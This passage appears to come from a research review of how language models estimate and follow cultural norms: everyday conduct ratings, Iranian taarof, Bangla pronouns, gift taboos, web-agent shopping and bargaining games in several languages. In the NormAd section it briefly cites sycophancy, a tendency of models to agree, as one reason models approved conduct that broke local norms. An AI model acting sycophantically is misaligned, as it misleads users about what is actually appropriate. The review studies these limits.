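The researchers ranked each model's 90 estimates by how close they were to the average of the others. The estimate for the United States came between 40th and 81st, depending on the model, so the match did not result from the models representing the United States as a typical society.

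Arif and colleagues found that models' default advice fitted English-speaking countries best, but they judged the advice against published profiles of each country's norms. These profiles may resemble models' training text more than survey answers do. If so, the comparison would overstate how well the default advice fits English-speaking countries.

### How models can beat most Americans and still misjudge societies

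Models seem far more capable within a single society. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* that models estimate everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants.

The same four researchers had reported a similar result the year before in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The study used 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus, and ratings from 555 Americans, who each judged 50 of the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any of the participants did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than 96 to 99 percent of them. The models also made some strange mistakes. On a scale of appropriateness from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a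 friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7.

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while people gave their own ratings. If five people rate a behaviour 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the average is 5, and a model that estimates 5.5 is closer to it than four of the five. Those four may know what most people think and disagree with it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who judge appropriateness are reporting the norm they perceive around them more than a personal preference. A fairer test would ask people to estimate the average as well.

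A model could score well even on this fairer test while knowing little about cultural differences, by giving every society the worldwide average for each scenario. Ramezani and Xu's fine-tuned model may have done this.

Comparing scenarios within one society mostly tests knowledge of norms shared around the world, such as restraint at funerals. Comparing societies on one scenario tests only knowledge of how they differ. This is how the same four models could reach correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 within societies but only 0.23 to 0.33 across them.

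How the models compared with individuals also varied between societies. In the 90-society data, GPT-5.4's estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than the personal ratings of 46 percent of its respondents were, on average across societies. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 82 percent. In the society where each model compared worst, it was between 2 and 17 percent. A model may give sensible advice about most everyday conduct almost anywhere and still be wrong about the local exceptions, which a newcomer most needs to ask about.

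### Knowledge, prompt or scale?

A model could make societies look too alike because it lacks information about them, because the prompt doesn't bring that information out, or because the model can't turn it into suitable numbers. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their tests. Some evidence does narrow the possibilities.

The models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, so a general reluctance to use the whole scale does not explain the compression. Compression stayed between 0.41 and 0.55 when the researchers used a scale from 0 to 100, and when they asked directly how appropriate a behaviour is in the named society. Shrinking all differences by the same factor would not explain the low cross-cultural accuracy either, because it leaves a correlation unchanged, as with Model 1.

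However, an unclear scale can reverse a model's answers. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models answer 42 European Social Survey questions, on topics such as trust and immigration, as respondents from 30 countries. On some questions, the models ranked the countries in reverse order. The reversal disappeared when Wang explained both ends of the scale in words, so the models' original answers had reflected some real differences between the countries, but in the wrong direction. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling's prompt already explained both ends of the scale, so this problem is unlikely to explain their results.

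Wang also varied how much the prompt revealed about the respondent. When the prompt gave only gender, age and year of birth, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent gain. A correlation of 0.52 is well above the figures for everyday norms, perhaps because news reports cover opinion on immigration far more often than opinion on crying in a library. But averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries ranked the countries about as well as the model did and estimated their levels more accurately, so a developer who has those results may do better to use them than to ask a model.

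Other researchers have found similar weaknesses using other questions. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that some models preserved part of the pattern across the 27 European Union states but got the levels wrong. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* found that models tend to understate how much moral attitudes differ between cultures. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' estimates for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly all six cultural dimensions.

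Models may do better when the prompt supplies facts about a society. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), models estimated the gap between people's willingness to pay for climate action and how willing they think others are. The prompts contained social, economic and climate data for each of 125 countries, and Claude's estimates correlated with the surveyed gaps at 0.77. But the prompts also gave people's actual willingness to pay, which is one of the two numbers that make up the gap, so part of the correlation may be simple arithmetic.

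The models might also know more about these norms than the prompts brought out. In the pumpkin example from Veselovsky and colleagues, naming Japan was enough to get the right answer. The prompts about everyday norms already named the society, so any hidden knowledge of norms must be harder to elicit. Naming a country can also bring out clichés. When Veselovsky and colleagues told models where the user lived, their stories became more stereotyped and more alike.

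### How far to trust survey-style tests

Survey questions are an unreliable way to study models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 opinion questions and varied only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the human data.

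The answer options a model is given can even create an apparent preference. When GPT-4o had to choose, its answers seemed to favor lives in some countries over others, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison once Khan and colleagues added a neutral option.

Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries would. With a simple prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average about six times the gap between people's answers in different countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, it was still about twice as large. As in Wang's study, the answers of people in another country were a better guide to a country's answers than the model's were.

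A model's success on one topic is also a poor guide to its success on another. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. Groupings that used only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance, both in the human data and in the models' answers. A model that knows where people disapprove of kissing may therefore know much less about where they expect guests to be punctual.

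Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this instability in twelve models that answered ten questions about values. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much the answers vary when researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is how much they vary when the wording changes, and σ_culture is how much the average answers vary between models. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models that researchers want to interpret. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one small model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, which is about the distance between some countries. The same change moved another model by only 0.11 units.

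How researchers get an answer from the model also matters. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked a small Mistral model to reason before answering questions from the World Values Survey. The average of many sampled answers was about as close to American opinion as one Western country is to another, but the single answer built from the model's most probable words was further from American opinion than Iranian opinion is.

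These problems are worst for tests of what a model itself values, because such questions have no correct answer. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling instead asked for estimates that they could check against people's ratings. They averaged five answers and found compression under every wording they tried. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more consistently than GPT-5.4 (the reliability of their averaged answers was 0.94 and 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1), but it was no better at identifying which societies were stricter, because it mostly repeated the same mistakes.

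## Do models follow local rules of politeness, hospitality and gift-giving?

The survey of 90 societies did not cover gifts or hospitality, and a guest could not learn from an average rating what to say when a host offers tea. Researchers have tested models on these customs by describing a scene and checking either how the model judges someone's conduct or what it says and does itself.

### When the first "no" is not a refusal

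In Iran, many offers follow taarof, a custom of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. For example, a guest who would like tea may decline the host's first offer to avoid being a burden. The host takes this as good manners and offers again, the guest declines again, and the host insists until the guest accepts. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes a ritual of three rounds that any Iranian child recognises. A host who took the first "no" literally would not serve tea to a guest who wanted it.

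A host cannot tell from the words alone whether a refusal is sincere. A guest who is full also says no, and may have to repeat it firmly before the host believes it. Some offers should be accepted immediately. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who brings a traditional tea for everyone at a meeting, where a chief executive who turned it down could seem disrespectful.

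The TaarofBench test consists of 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, including gifts, invitations, compliments and paying the bill. Each scenario names a setting in Iran, gives the two speakers' roles and ends with a remark that the model must reply to. For instance, a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", and the model, playing the passenger, should insist on paying. Persian custom calls for taarof in about 70 percent of the scenarios, and in the rest it would be out of place.

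GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected conduct, which the researchers had drawn from academic and cultural sources. Its verdicts matched human verdicts 94 percent of the time on a sample of 50 replies. Three groups of 11 people also answered 30 of the scenarios.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
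| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

When custom called for taarof, the models scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers and no better than people from other countries. They could get their high scores in the last column with little knowledge of Iran, because taking every offer at face value usually gives the right answer in those scenarios. All five models date from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of that Llama model trained further on Persian text.

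When Sadr and colleagues removed the mention of Iran from their prompts, the scores of the larger models (GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek) hardly changed. Writing the prompts in Persian helped much more, raising DeepSeek's score from 36.6 to 68.6 percent and GPT-4o's by 33 points, so these models had learned a good deal about taarof that English prompts did not bring out. The effect of prompt language is much clearer here than it was for survey ratings of everyday norms, perhaps because taarof relies on set phrases that models produce more readily in Persian.

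Some of the correct replies were based on the wrong norm. In one scenario, a woman at a restaurant offers to pay, and taarof requires her friend to insist on paying instead. GPT-4o insisted, but its explanation was that men customarily pay, whereas taarof requires the same insistence whoever makes the offer. In matched scenarios, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6 percent of the time with women and 30.9 percent with men, so gender norms may account for part of its success.

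### Can a model learn taarof?

Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3 8B. They kept 105 scenarios for testing and built 532 training examples from the rest. They compared three methods: putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on good replies, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse reply.

On the test scenarios that called for taarof, the untrained model scored 37.2 percent. The worked examples raised this to 57.6 percent, fine-tuning on good replies to 59.0 percent, and preference training to 79.5 percent, close to the native speakers' 81.8 percent.

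The model does not seem to have achieved this gain by refusing every offer, because its score on scenarios where taarof is out of place rose from 63.0 to 70.4 percent after preference training. But that is a rise from 17 to 19 correct replies out of 27, and 27 scenarios are too few to rule out a small increase in needless refusals.

The trained model also repeated phrases that did not fit the scene. At a cinema, it insisted on paying for a friend's popcorn because the friend was "a guest in our home". The judge accepted this reply because it followed the ritual. The researchers kept all variants of a scenario in the same set, so the model did not see near-copies of the test in training, but the training and test scenarios probably still shared many of the 30 types of taarof the researchers identified. The result is good evidence that a small model can apply a custom it was trained on to new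 scenes, but it is not evidence about customs missing from the training examples. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) makes the related criticism that TaarofBench covers one very particular kind of interaction and cannot represent a whole culture.

### Too direct in Persian, too formal in Bangla

A general measure of politeness would have missed most of these errors. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that sorts text into four levels of politeness. The program rated 84.5 percent of the replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met the expectations of taarof. In one scenario, a co-worker offers to share lunch and the model answers that it would love to try some. That is a friendly reply in many places, but in Iran a person is expected to refuse first.

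In Bangla, most models err by being too formal, so asking models to be more polite in general would not solve the problem. The language has three words for "you". People say *apni* to elders, strangers and those in authority, *tumi* to peers, and *tui* to close friends, siblings and children. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,719 items written by native speakers in Bangladesh. Most models were far more often too formal than too familiar, and tended to choose *apni* where the situation called for *tumi* or *tui*. Their errors were concentrated in informal settings and in cases where an older person speaks to a younger one. Sijan and colleagues suspect that this is because Bangla training text is mostly formal.

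Still, the best scores were fairly high. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 81 percent of the items on pronouns of address right, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 87 percent on social customs, which include hospitality, greetings and refusals. But the questions were multiple-choice, and random guessing would get 25 percent on the customs and 42 percent on the pronouns, where the researchers often accepted two answers.

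Bangladeshi annotators considered two pronouns acceptable in 157 of the 590 pronoun items. In those items, five of the six models whose probabilities the researchers could read typically put almost all the probability on one pronoun, just as they did when only one was acceptable. Such a model may treat an acceptable form of address as a mistake.

The models also had a default within Bangladesh, where Hindu and Muslim families use different words for some relatives. Most models used Muslim terms in Hindu settings more often than the reverse, even when the prompt stated the person's religion or gave a typically Hindu name. Each model made only 24 to 65 such errors, but they show how a model can adapt to a country and still apply the majority's norms to a minority.

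### Judging etiquette in 75 countries

TaarofBench and BanglaSocialBench each cover one society in depth. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NormAd*, covered many more, with about 2,600 short situations from 75 countries. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable, and may answer yes, no or neutral. The situation itself never mentions a country. The researchers supplied the context separately, in three versions:

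- The country alone, in this case Egypt.
- The country and a broad value, such as appreciation for the host's effort.
- The explicit rule that guests should leave a little food to signify abundance.

Michael's mistake is plain from the rule, but spotting it from the country alone requires knowledge of the Egyptian custom. The table gives the scores of the best models, which date from 2023 and 2024.

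| Context | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Explicit rule | 81.8% (Mistral 7B), 87.6% (GPT-4) | 95.6% |

GPT-4 had an advantage because a version of it wrote the situations. The human score for country and value comes from only 36 situations, which students from India, China and South Korea judged for their own countries. No person could match that score for all 75 countries.

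Models were better at approving of conduct that followed a norm than at objecting to conduct that broke one. Rao and colleagues attribute this partly to sycophancy, a tendency of models to agree. The way the situations are written may also contribute. A reader learns from the text that Michael means well, but has to know the Egyptian custom to see that he did anything wrong. A model that doesn't know the custom therefore has good reason to approve. This explanation fits the finding that models objected more reliably when the context was more specific.

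Models did worst on the neutral situations, where they scored 42 percent even with an explicit rule, while people scored 98 percent. Part of this gap comes from how the test defines "neutral". In a Mexican example, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to another friend who arrives unexpectedly. The rule supplied is that guests may compliment food whatever they think of it. The correct answer is "neutral", because the rule has nothing to do with sharing. A model that answers "yes" is marked wrong, even though that is a sensible judgment of Alex's behaviour.

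*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) examined this problem in newer models. One of its prompts has the model judge separately whether the context is relevant and whether the action is acceptable. The paper reports a score called J, which equals 1 minus the figures for false accepts, where the model accepts an unacceptable action, and false rejects, where it rejects an acceptable one.

| Model | Context | J | False accepts | False rejects |
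|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Country | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3.8 | Country | 0.878 | 0.082 | 0.039 |
| Mistral 7B | Explicit rule | 0.851 | 0.139 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.8 | Explicit rule | 0.965 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.6 | Explicit rule | 0.964 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

Current models therefore make few mistakes when given the rule, and their bias towards approval is now small. When given only the country, Gemini 3.8 still wrongly approved more often than it wrongly objected, but it did far better than the small Mistral model. These scores can't be compared directly with the older percentages.

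### One present in three countries

The older models did worst on gifts and best on eating among NormAd's four categories. Gifts were sometimes their worst category even when they were given the explicit rule. Rao and colleagues attribute this to how detailed the rules about gifts are, covering the number of items, their colour and how to present them. In TaarofBench, however, all five models did best on gifts.

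To see the difference, suppose a manager wants to give an employee an end-of-year present and asks a model to choose between a bottle of wine, a clock and a bouquet of white lilies.

In Iran, the model should rule out the wine because alcohol is prohibited there, as Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*. The model should also prepare the manager for a polite refusal, since a manager who took it literally would take the present back. According to Sadr and colleagues, the employee should first decline with something like "You shouldn't have", and the giver commonly insists that the gift is only something small.

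Whether a recipient should refuse a gift at first can depend on the occasion and the relationship. If a branch manager hands out souvenirs to honoured guests at a gala dinner, a guest who declines may seem disrespectful. A model therefore needs information about who is giving what to whom, and where, to give appropriate advice.

In China, a gift of wine can express respect and goodwill, but a clock is unlucky because giving one is associated with a phrase about "sending off to the end". It is especially unlucky for a celebration such as the birth of a child. Qiu and colleagues had three native speakers from each country check customs like this one.

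*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) lists lilies, lotus flowers, camellias and white flowers in general as gifts to avoid in Japan, because people there associate them with funerals. A bouquet containing lilies would therefore be wrong for a manager who wants to say thank you.

As with the wrapped present in Indonesia, knowing to be respectful is not enough to tell a model what to do, so it has to learn about clocks and white flowers separately. Sadr and colleagues note, however, that the first refusal is also part of Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette, so a model could have learned it from text from several cultures and applied it to Iran. This probably explains why the models did comparatively well on gifts in TaarofBench, which tested what to say, and badly in NormAd, where details of the object mattered more.

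A rule that is correct for a country overall may not hold in every region. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of regional differences within India, asks people in each region whether a recipient should open a gift in front of the giver.

NormAd, SocialCC and the scenarios by Arif and colleagues all draw on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that describes each country's customs, and TaarofBench uses it for some scenarios. The Atlas is a reasonable source because it relies on interviews with community members and checks by experts. But it mostly describes a country's dominant culture, and an error in it could affect several tests at once. It is also public, so models may have been trained on the rules in the same form the tests use.

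### Noticing the problem without a hint

The manager in this example asks which present to choose, which prompts the model to consider customs. But users often ask for the wrong thing. Qiu and colleagues tested this with CASA, a set of requests to web agents, models that can browse websites and act on them. The requests cover shopping and discussion forums in 17 countries. In one, a user asks for a clock with a loud ticking sound as a present for a friend in China who has just had a baby. A good assistant would point out the problem before buying anything.

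The models seldom recognised the broken norm. On the shopping requests, GPT-4 did so 22 percent of the time in ordinary chat but only 5 percent as a web agent. GPT-4o fell from 18 to 8 percent on the same requests, and from 57 to 8 percent on the forum requests. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents pick out the keywords they need for the task and overlook the rest. For example, an agent might pick out "clock" and "loud" but overlook "China".

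The agents' instructions also discouraged objections. They included two examples of ordinary tasks and told the agent to answer "N/A" if a task was impossible, but did not mention customs. When the researchers added that a request could be impossible because it broke a cultural norm, and gave two examples of such requests, GPT-4's recognition rate rose to 32 percent. However, the share of acceptable shopping requests that it handled well fell from 91 to 72 percent.

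In a second test, the user made a harmless request for a present for the same friend, but the website offered only clocks. GPT-4o chose an unsuitable item in 46 percent of such cases. The other 54 percent do not all reflect good judgment, because the researchers also counted an agent as avoiding the mistake if it stopped. On general shopping and forum tasks, GPT-4o succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Web agents have improved greatly since these tests in 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current agent would buy the clock.

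Wu and colleagues examined the same weakness in conversation. They wrote 3,060 scenarios involving people from 60 countries, including colleagues in multicultural workplaces, students and friends. One model is instructed to suggest something that would offend a third person. The tested model is given everyone's nationality and responds. If it accepts the suggestion, the first model follows up with a question about whether there might be a problem.

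A model can know a local gift-giving norm but not apply it until asked. In one conversation, GPT-4o plays a Japanese schoolboy whose classmate suggests giving lilies to a Japanese friend who has just got into college. GPT-4o calls this "a great idea" and proposes adding a card. When the classmate then asks whether lilies suit someone from Japan, it replies that people there can associate them with funerals and suggests a bonsai tree instead.

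Across all the scenarios, GPT-4o noticed the conflict without a hint in 45 percent of conversations and showed knowledge of the relevant custom in 61 percent. GPT-4.1, from 2025, noticed more often (69 percent) but showed that knowledge slightly less often (58 percent). A model can evidently detect a conflict without knowing the custom behind it. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch woman because they are associated with death in China. It did not know that they suggest mourning in the Netherlands, so its choice was right only because the two norms happened to agree. The same reasoning would lead a model to warn people against a harmless gift in countries where the flower has no such meaning. GPT-4o judged the conversations, and its verdicts on noticing and on knowledge of customs matched human ones 88 percent of the time.

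Real users seldom list everyone's nationality, and they may reveal what matters only gradually. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated such conversations for ten regions of East and Southeast Asia, with taboos that the assistant had to infer. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-5 mini gave the best help. In one sample conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father arranging a wedding tea ceremony at a hotel says he will bring ritual items. The assistant drafts a clause for the hotel to sign, but the father has to point out that it omits fire safety and his incense. The model that judged the conversation still gave the assistant full marks for helpfulness, so a high score does not guarantee that the assistant anticipated the problem.

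### Knowing the rule and keeping it

Newer models judge conduct well when given the explicit rule, but following a rule in their own replies can be harder. *LoSoNA* (2026) tested this in group conversations, using norms specific to a group rather than a country. The table shows how often models adapted to the group's norm, first with a plain prompt and then with information about the norm.

| Model | Plain prompt | With information about the norm |
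|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the models' scores with the plain prompt are too close to rank. The models differed much more once they had the information. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly adapted, while GPT-5.5 barely changed. If GPT-5.5 behaved the same way with national customs, it might accept the first cup of tea even after being told that an Iranian host expects to offer it three times.

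## Does a model bargain by local custom?

In bargaining, too, people don't always mean their words literally. A seller's price may be final in one place and open to negotiation in another. Where haggling is acceptable, norms also govern who names the first price, how far an opening offer may be from the price both sides expect, how many rounds are proper, and when a buyer can leave without giving offence. An AI system that shops for someone needs to know all of these norms.

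According to AFAR's *How to Haggle without Being a Jerk*, a buyer may walk away from a deal however much tea they have drunk with the vendor, but should never name a price and then refuse to pay it. Its writer saw tourists in Egypt who, instead of just saying no, offered a price they felt sure the vendor would reject, and the vendor accepted. The anthropologist Mason, writing for the website Arab America, says tea usually comes after the bargaining and would probably get in the way if drunk earlier. The two guides place the tea at different points, so a model that had learned from only one could misread the situation.

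### How people bargain

Dindaroglu and Ertac (2024), in *An empirical study of sequential offer bargaining during the Festival of Sacrifice*, recorded 1,077 real bargains at a sheep market in Izmir, Turkey, in the days before the festival in 2011. Buyers asked the price, and the seller almost always made the first offer. Opening prices averaged 751 lira, and sale prices averaged 674 lira. These figures suggest that sellers did not start at several times the price they expected, although the difference between them is not the typical discount, because most openings never led to a sale. Bargains averaged 2.6 rounds and just under three minutes.

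Only 23 percent of the bargains ended in a sale, and buyers often left without making a counter-offer. Leaving seems to be an ordinary part of bargaining in this market, since 58 percent of buyers still bought at least one sheep before going home. Sales were more likely when buyers mentioned that they came from the seller's hometown or had bought from the seller before. A third person mediated in 78 bargains. Traditionally, the mediator joins the buyer's and seller's hands and doesn't let go until they agree.

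Customers in Vienna's shops rarely haggle. For *When the Price You See Is Not the Price You Get* (Shelegia and Sherman, 2014), researchers asked for a discount at nearly 300 stores and got one about 40 percent of the time. The published version, *Bargaining at Retail Stores*, reports a median discount of 10 percent and finds that small firms and stores selling more expensive goods were more likely to agree. A model that treated every price in Vienna as fixed would behave like most customers there, but its user would miss many discounts. The study measured whether shops agreed to the request, not whether the staff thought it rude.

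These studies do not directly compare Turks with Austrians, because one covers livestock and the other shops. Dindaroglu and Ertac describe the sheep market as one of the few in a modern economy where this style of bargaining still dominates, so a model that haggled over everything in Izmir would probably make mistakes too.

### Do models know where bargaining is acceptable?

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* provides the only direct measure of how well models estimate local bargaining norms. It compares GPT-5's estimates with survey ratings from 90 societies. For bargaining, the two correlated across societies at only 0.12 on average, among the lowest figures for the 15 behaviours studied, which means the estimates account for only about 1 percent of the variation between societies.

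However, none of the survey's ten situations was a market or a shop, where people usually haggle. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* defines bargaining as exchanging "goods, services, or privileges". GPT-5 may be more accurate about bazaars, which guidebooks discuss at length. The ratings also cover only whether bargaining is acceptable, so they can't show whether a model can open a negotiation properly or tell when to stop.

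The same survey includes 22 societies with comparable data from two decades earlier. Their average rating of bargaining did not change, but the rating rose in 9 societies and fell in most of the others. The average rating of singing did not change either, and its changes within individual societies were only about half as large as those for bargaining. Some of these changes reflect differences between the people who took part in each survey. Still, a model that learned a country's bargaining norms from text written in 2003 could be out of date in either direction.

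### The same games in four languages

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 bargaining games between pairs drawn from four older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models played in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi under the same rules and incentives.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a pot of, for example, 100 units. If the other player accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. The players could exchange several messages before a decision.

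| Language | Acceptance rate | Average first offer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and first offers were significantly lower in Punjabi than in any other language. First offers can't explain the lower acceptance in Gujarati, because they were almost the same as in English. Negotiations were also about half a turn longer in all three Indian languages.

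The acceptance rates may make failed talks look more common than they were. If the pot was always 100 units and failed games paid nothing, the players' average earnings in English should add up to about 93 units, but they add up to 98. In Gujarati they add up to 94 instead of 84. Some games that the researchers didn't count as accepted must have paid out. Judging by the earnings, about 2 percent of English games and 6 percent of Gujarati games failed, so the difference between the languages remains but is smaller.

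The Buy-Sell Game is closer to haggling. The seller has a lowest acceptable price, the buyer has a highest one, and the price they agree on divides the 20 units between those limits. Sellers gained 7.1 units on average in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages, but these differences were not statistically significant. Punjabi negotiations took slightly longer than English ones (3.4 rounds versus 3.1), but nearly all games in every language ended in a deal.

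The choice of model mattered far more than the language. In English, GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 units as the seller, while GPT-3.5 gained less than 1. In Gujarati, GPT-4o's gain fell to between 13 and 17 units, a sizeable change that the average across all models doesn't show.

In a third game, players traded two kinds of resources. The models exchanged about 16 percent more goods in the Indian languages than in English but ended up with much the same holdings. The effects of language differed across the three games, which suggests that each language does not bring a consistent bargaining style with it.

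For the Indian languages, the prompt told each player that it spoke and bargained only in that language and should "negotiate accordingly", but the main English games had no such instruction. This complicates the comparison with English, because a model might take the instruction as an invitation to act out a stereotype. The main Ultimatum results were similar when Sinha and colleagues reworded the instruction and when they wrote it in the relevant Indian language, so its exact wording probably isn't responsible for them.

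### Stubborn buyers in English and Korean

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) used a newer model and more realistic goods. They took 12 advertisements for items such as bikes, phones and furniture from Craigslist, an American classifieds website. Two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash played the buyer and the seller, each with a private target price. The seller opened at the listed price, and the two then alternated for up to 16 turns.

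Eom and Khandwekar varied the language of the negotiation (English or Korean), whether the seller urgently needed cash, and whether the buyer was cooperative, neutral or headstrong. They prompted headstrong buyers to hold firmly to their target price and concede slowly. They analysed 430 negotiations after excluding two runs that software could not read.

| Buyer | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
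|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages, but sellers then conceded much more in Korean. Eom and Khandwekar measured concessions as a share of the gap between the buyer's and seller's private target prices. If the buyer of a bike hoped to pay $100 and the seller hoped to get $200, the seller would come down by about $35 more in Korean, and the buyer would go up by about $9 less.

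Agreed prices were also lower in Korean. In the bike example, the average price would be $151 in English and $126 in Korean. Eom and Khandwekar warn that these averages cover only successful negotiations, and that language affected which ones succeeded. But cooperative buyers reached a deal nearly every time in both languages, and they also paid less in Korean, about $170 instead of $194 when the seller was not in a hurry and $143 instead of $175 when the seller needed cash. The lower prices are therefore probably not just a result of which deals went through.

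Much of the gap in agreement arose because the models walked away from 39 percent of negotiations in English, compared with 16 percent in Korean. In English, neutral buyers facing an unhurried seller reached a deal only 11 percent of the time, mostly because the buyer treated its target price as a hard limit. A different prompt might have removed much of this gap.

Sellers also phrased their messages more gently in Korean. Another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, labelled the turns that threatened the other side's dignity, for instance by rejecting an offer. Sellers softened 11.7 percent of these in Korean and 3.6 percent in English. Nobody formally checked the labels against human judgments, and the difference does not show that politeness caused the extra deals.

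When Qwen3.7 Flash played both buyer and seller, the agreement rate rose from 34.7 percent in English to 48.6 percent in Korean. The margin of error includes no difference, but Qwen's sellers also conceded more in Korean. Together, these results support the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Is a change with language adaptation?

These results do not show that the models bargained as Koreans or Gujaratis do. A change counts as adaptation only if it moves towards local norms, and neither study measured how people in those societies bargain. Sinha and colleagues had no human participants and say that their results are not evidence about real negotiation practices or cultural norms. Eom and Khandwekar likewise write that their study "says nothing about Korean markets or human negotiators".

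The missing human figures matter because they would show whether switching languages moves the model towards local practice or away from it. Suppose a model playing the seller gives up 30 percent of the distance between the two targets in English and 65 percent in Korean. If Korean sellers typically give up 60 percent, switching to Korean narrows the gap between the model and those sellers from 30 percentage points to 5. If they typically give up 35 percent, the same switch widens the gap from 5 points to 30. Only the first case could count as adaptation, although the model behaves the same way in both.

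In the Korean study, Gemini reached a deal in 77 percent of its Korean-language negotiations and Qwen in 49 percent, with the same goods, targets and instructions. At most one of these rates can match how often Korean buyers and sellers would reach a deal if given the same task.

A model that reaches more agreements is not necessarily following local custom more closely. In the Izmir sheep market, more than three-quarters of bargains ended without a sale, although buyers there could try another seller a few steps away. A model that closed nearly every deal in that market might concede too much or fail to use an accepted way of pressuring the seller.

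Several other things could make a model bargain differently in another language. It may know Gujarati less well than English, which could cause more misunderstandings and longer talks. In the Korean study, the researchers translated the buyer's persona along with the conversation, and the instruction to be headstrong may sound milder in Korean. The buyer and seller also always used the same language, so the results can't show whether the change came from the buyer's use of Korean or the seller's.

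It is unclear whether the model should have changed its behaviour, because Eom and Khandwekar kept the American locations and dollar prices in the Korean version. A Korean speaker buying a used bike in Los Angeles may want an assistant that follows local custom, in which case the model should have bargained the same way in both languages. Whatever the cause, users could get different prices depending on the language they choose.

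### Comparing models with people

To find out whether a model adapts, researchers would have to give people and models the same bargaining task. Pairs of Koreans and pairs of Americans could negotiate over the same kinds of goods, with the same private limits and real money at stake, and models would then play under the same rules. Adair, Sycara and Lewis (2012) took a similar approach with people, comparing how Iranians negotiate with one another to how North Americans do.

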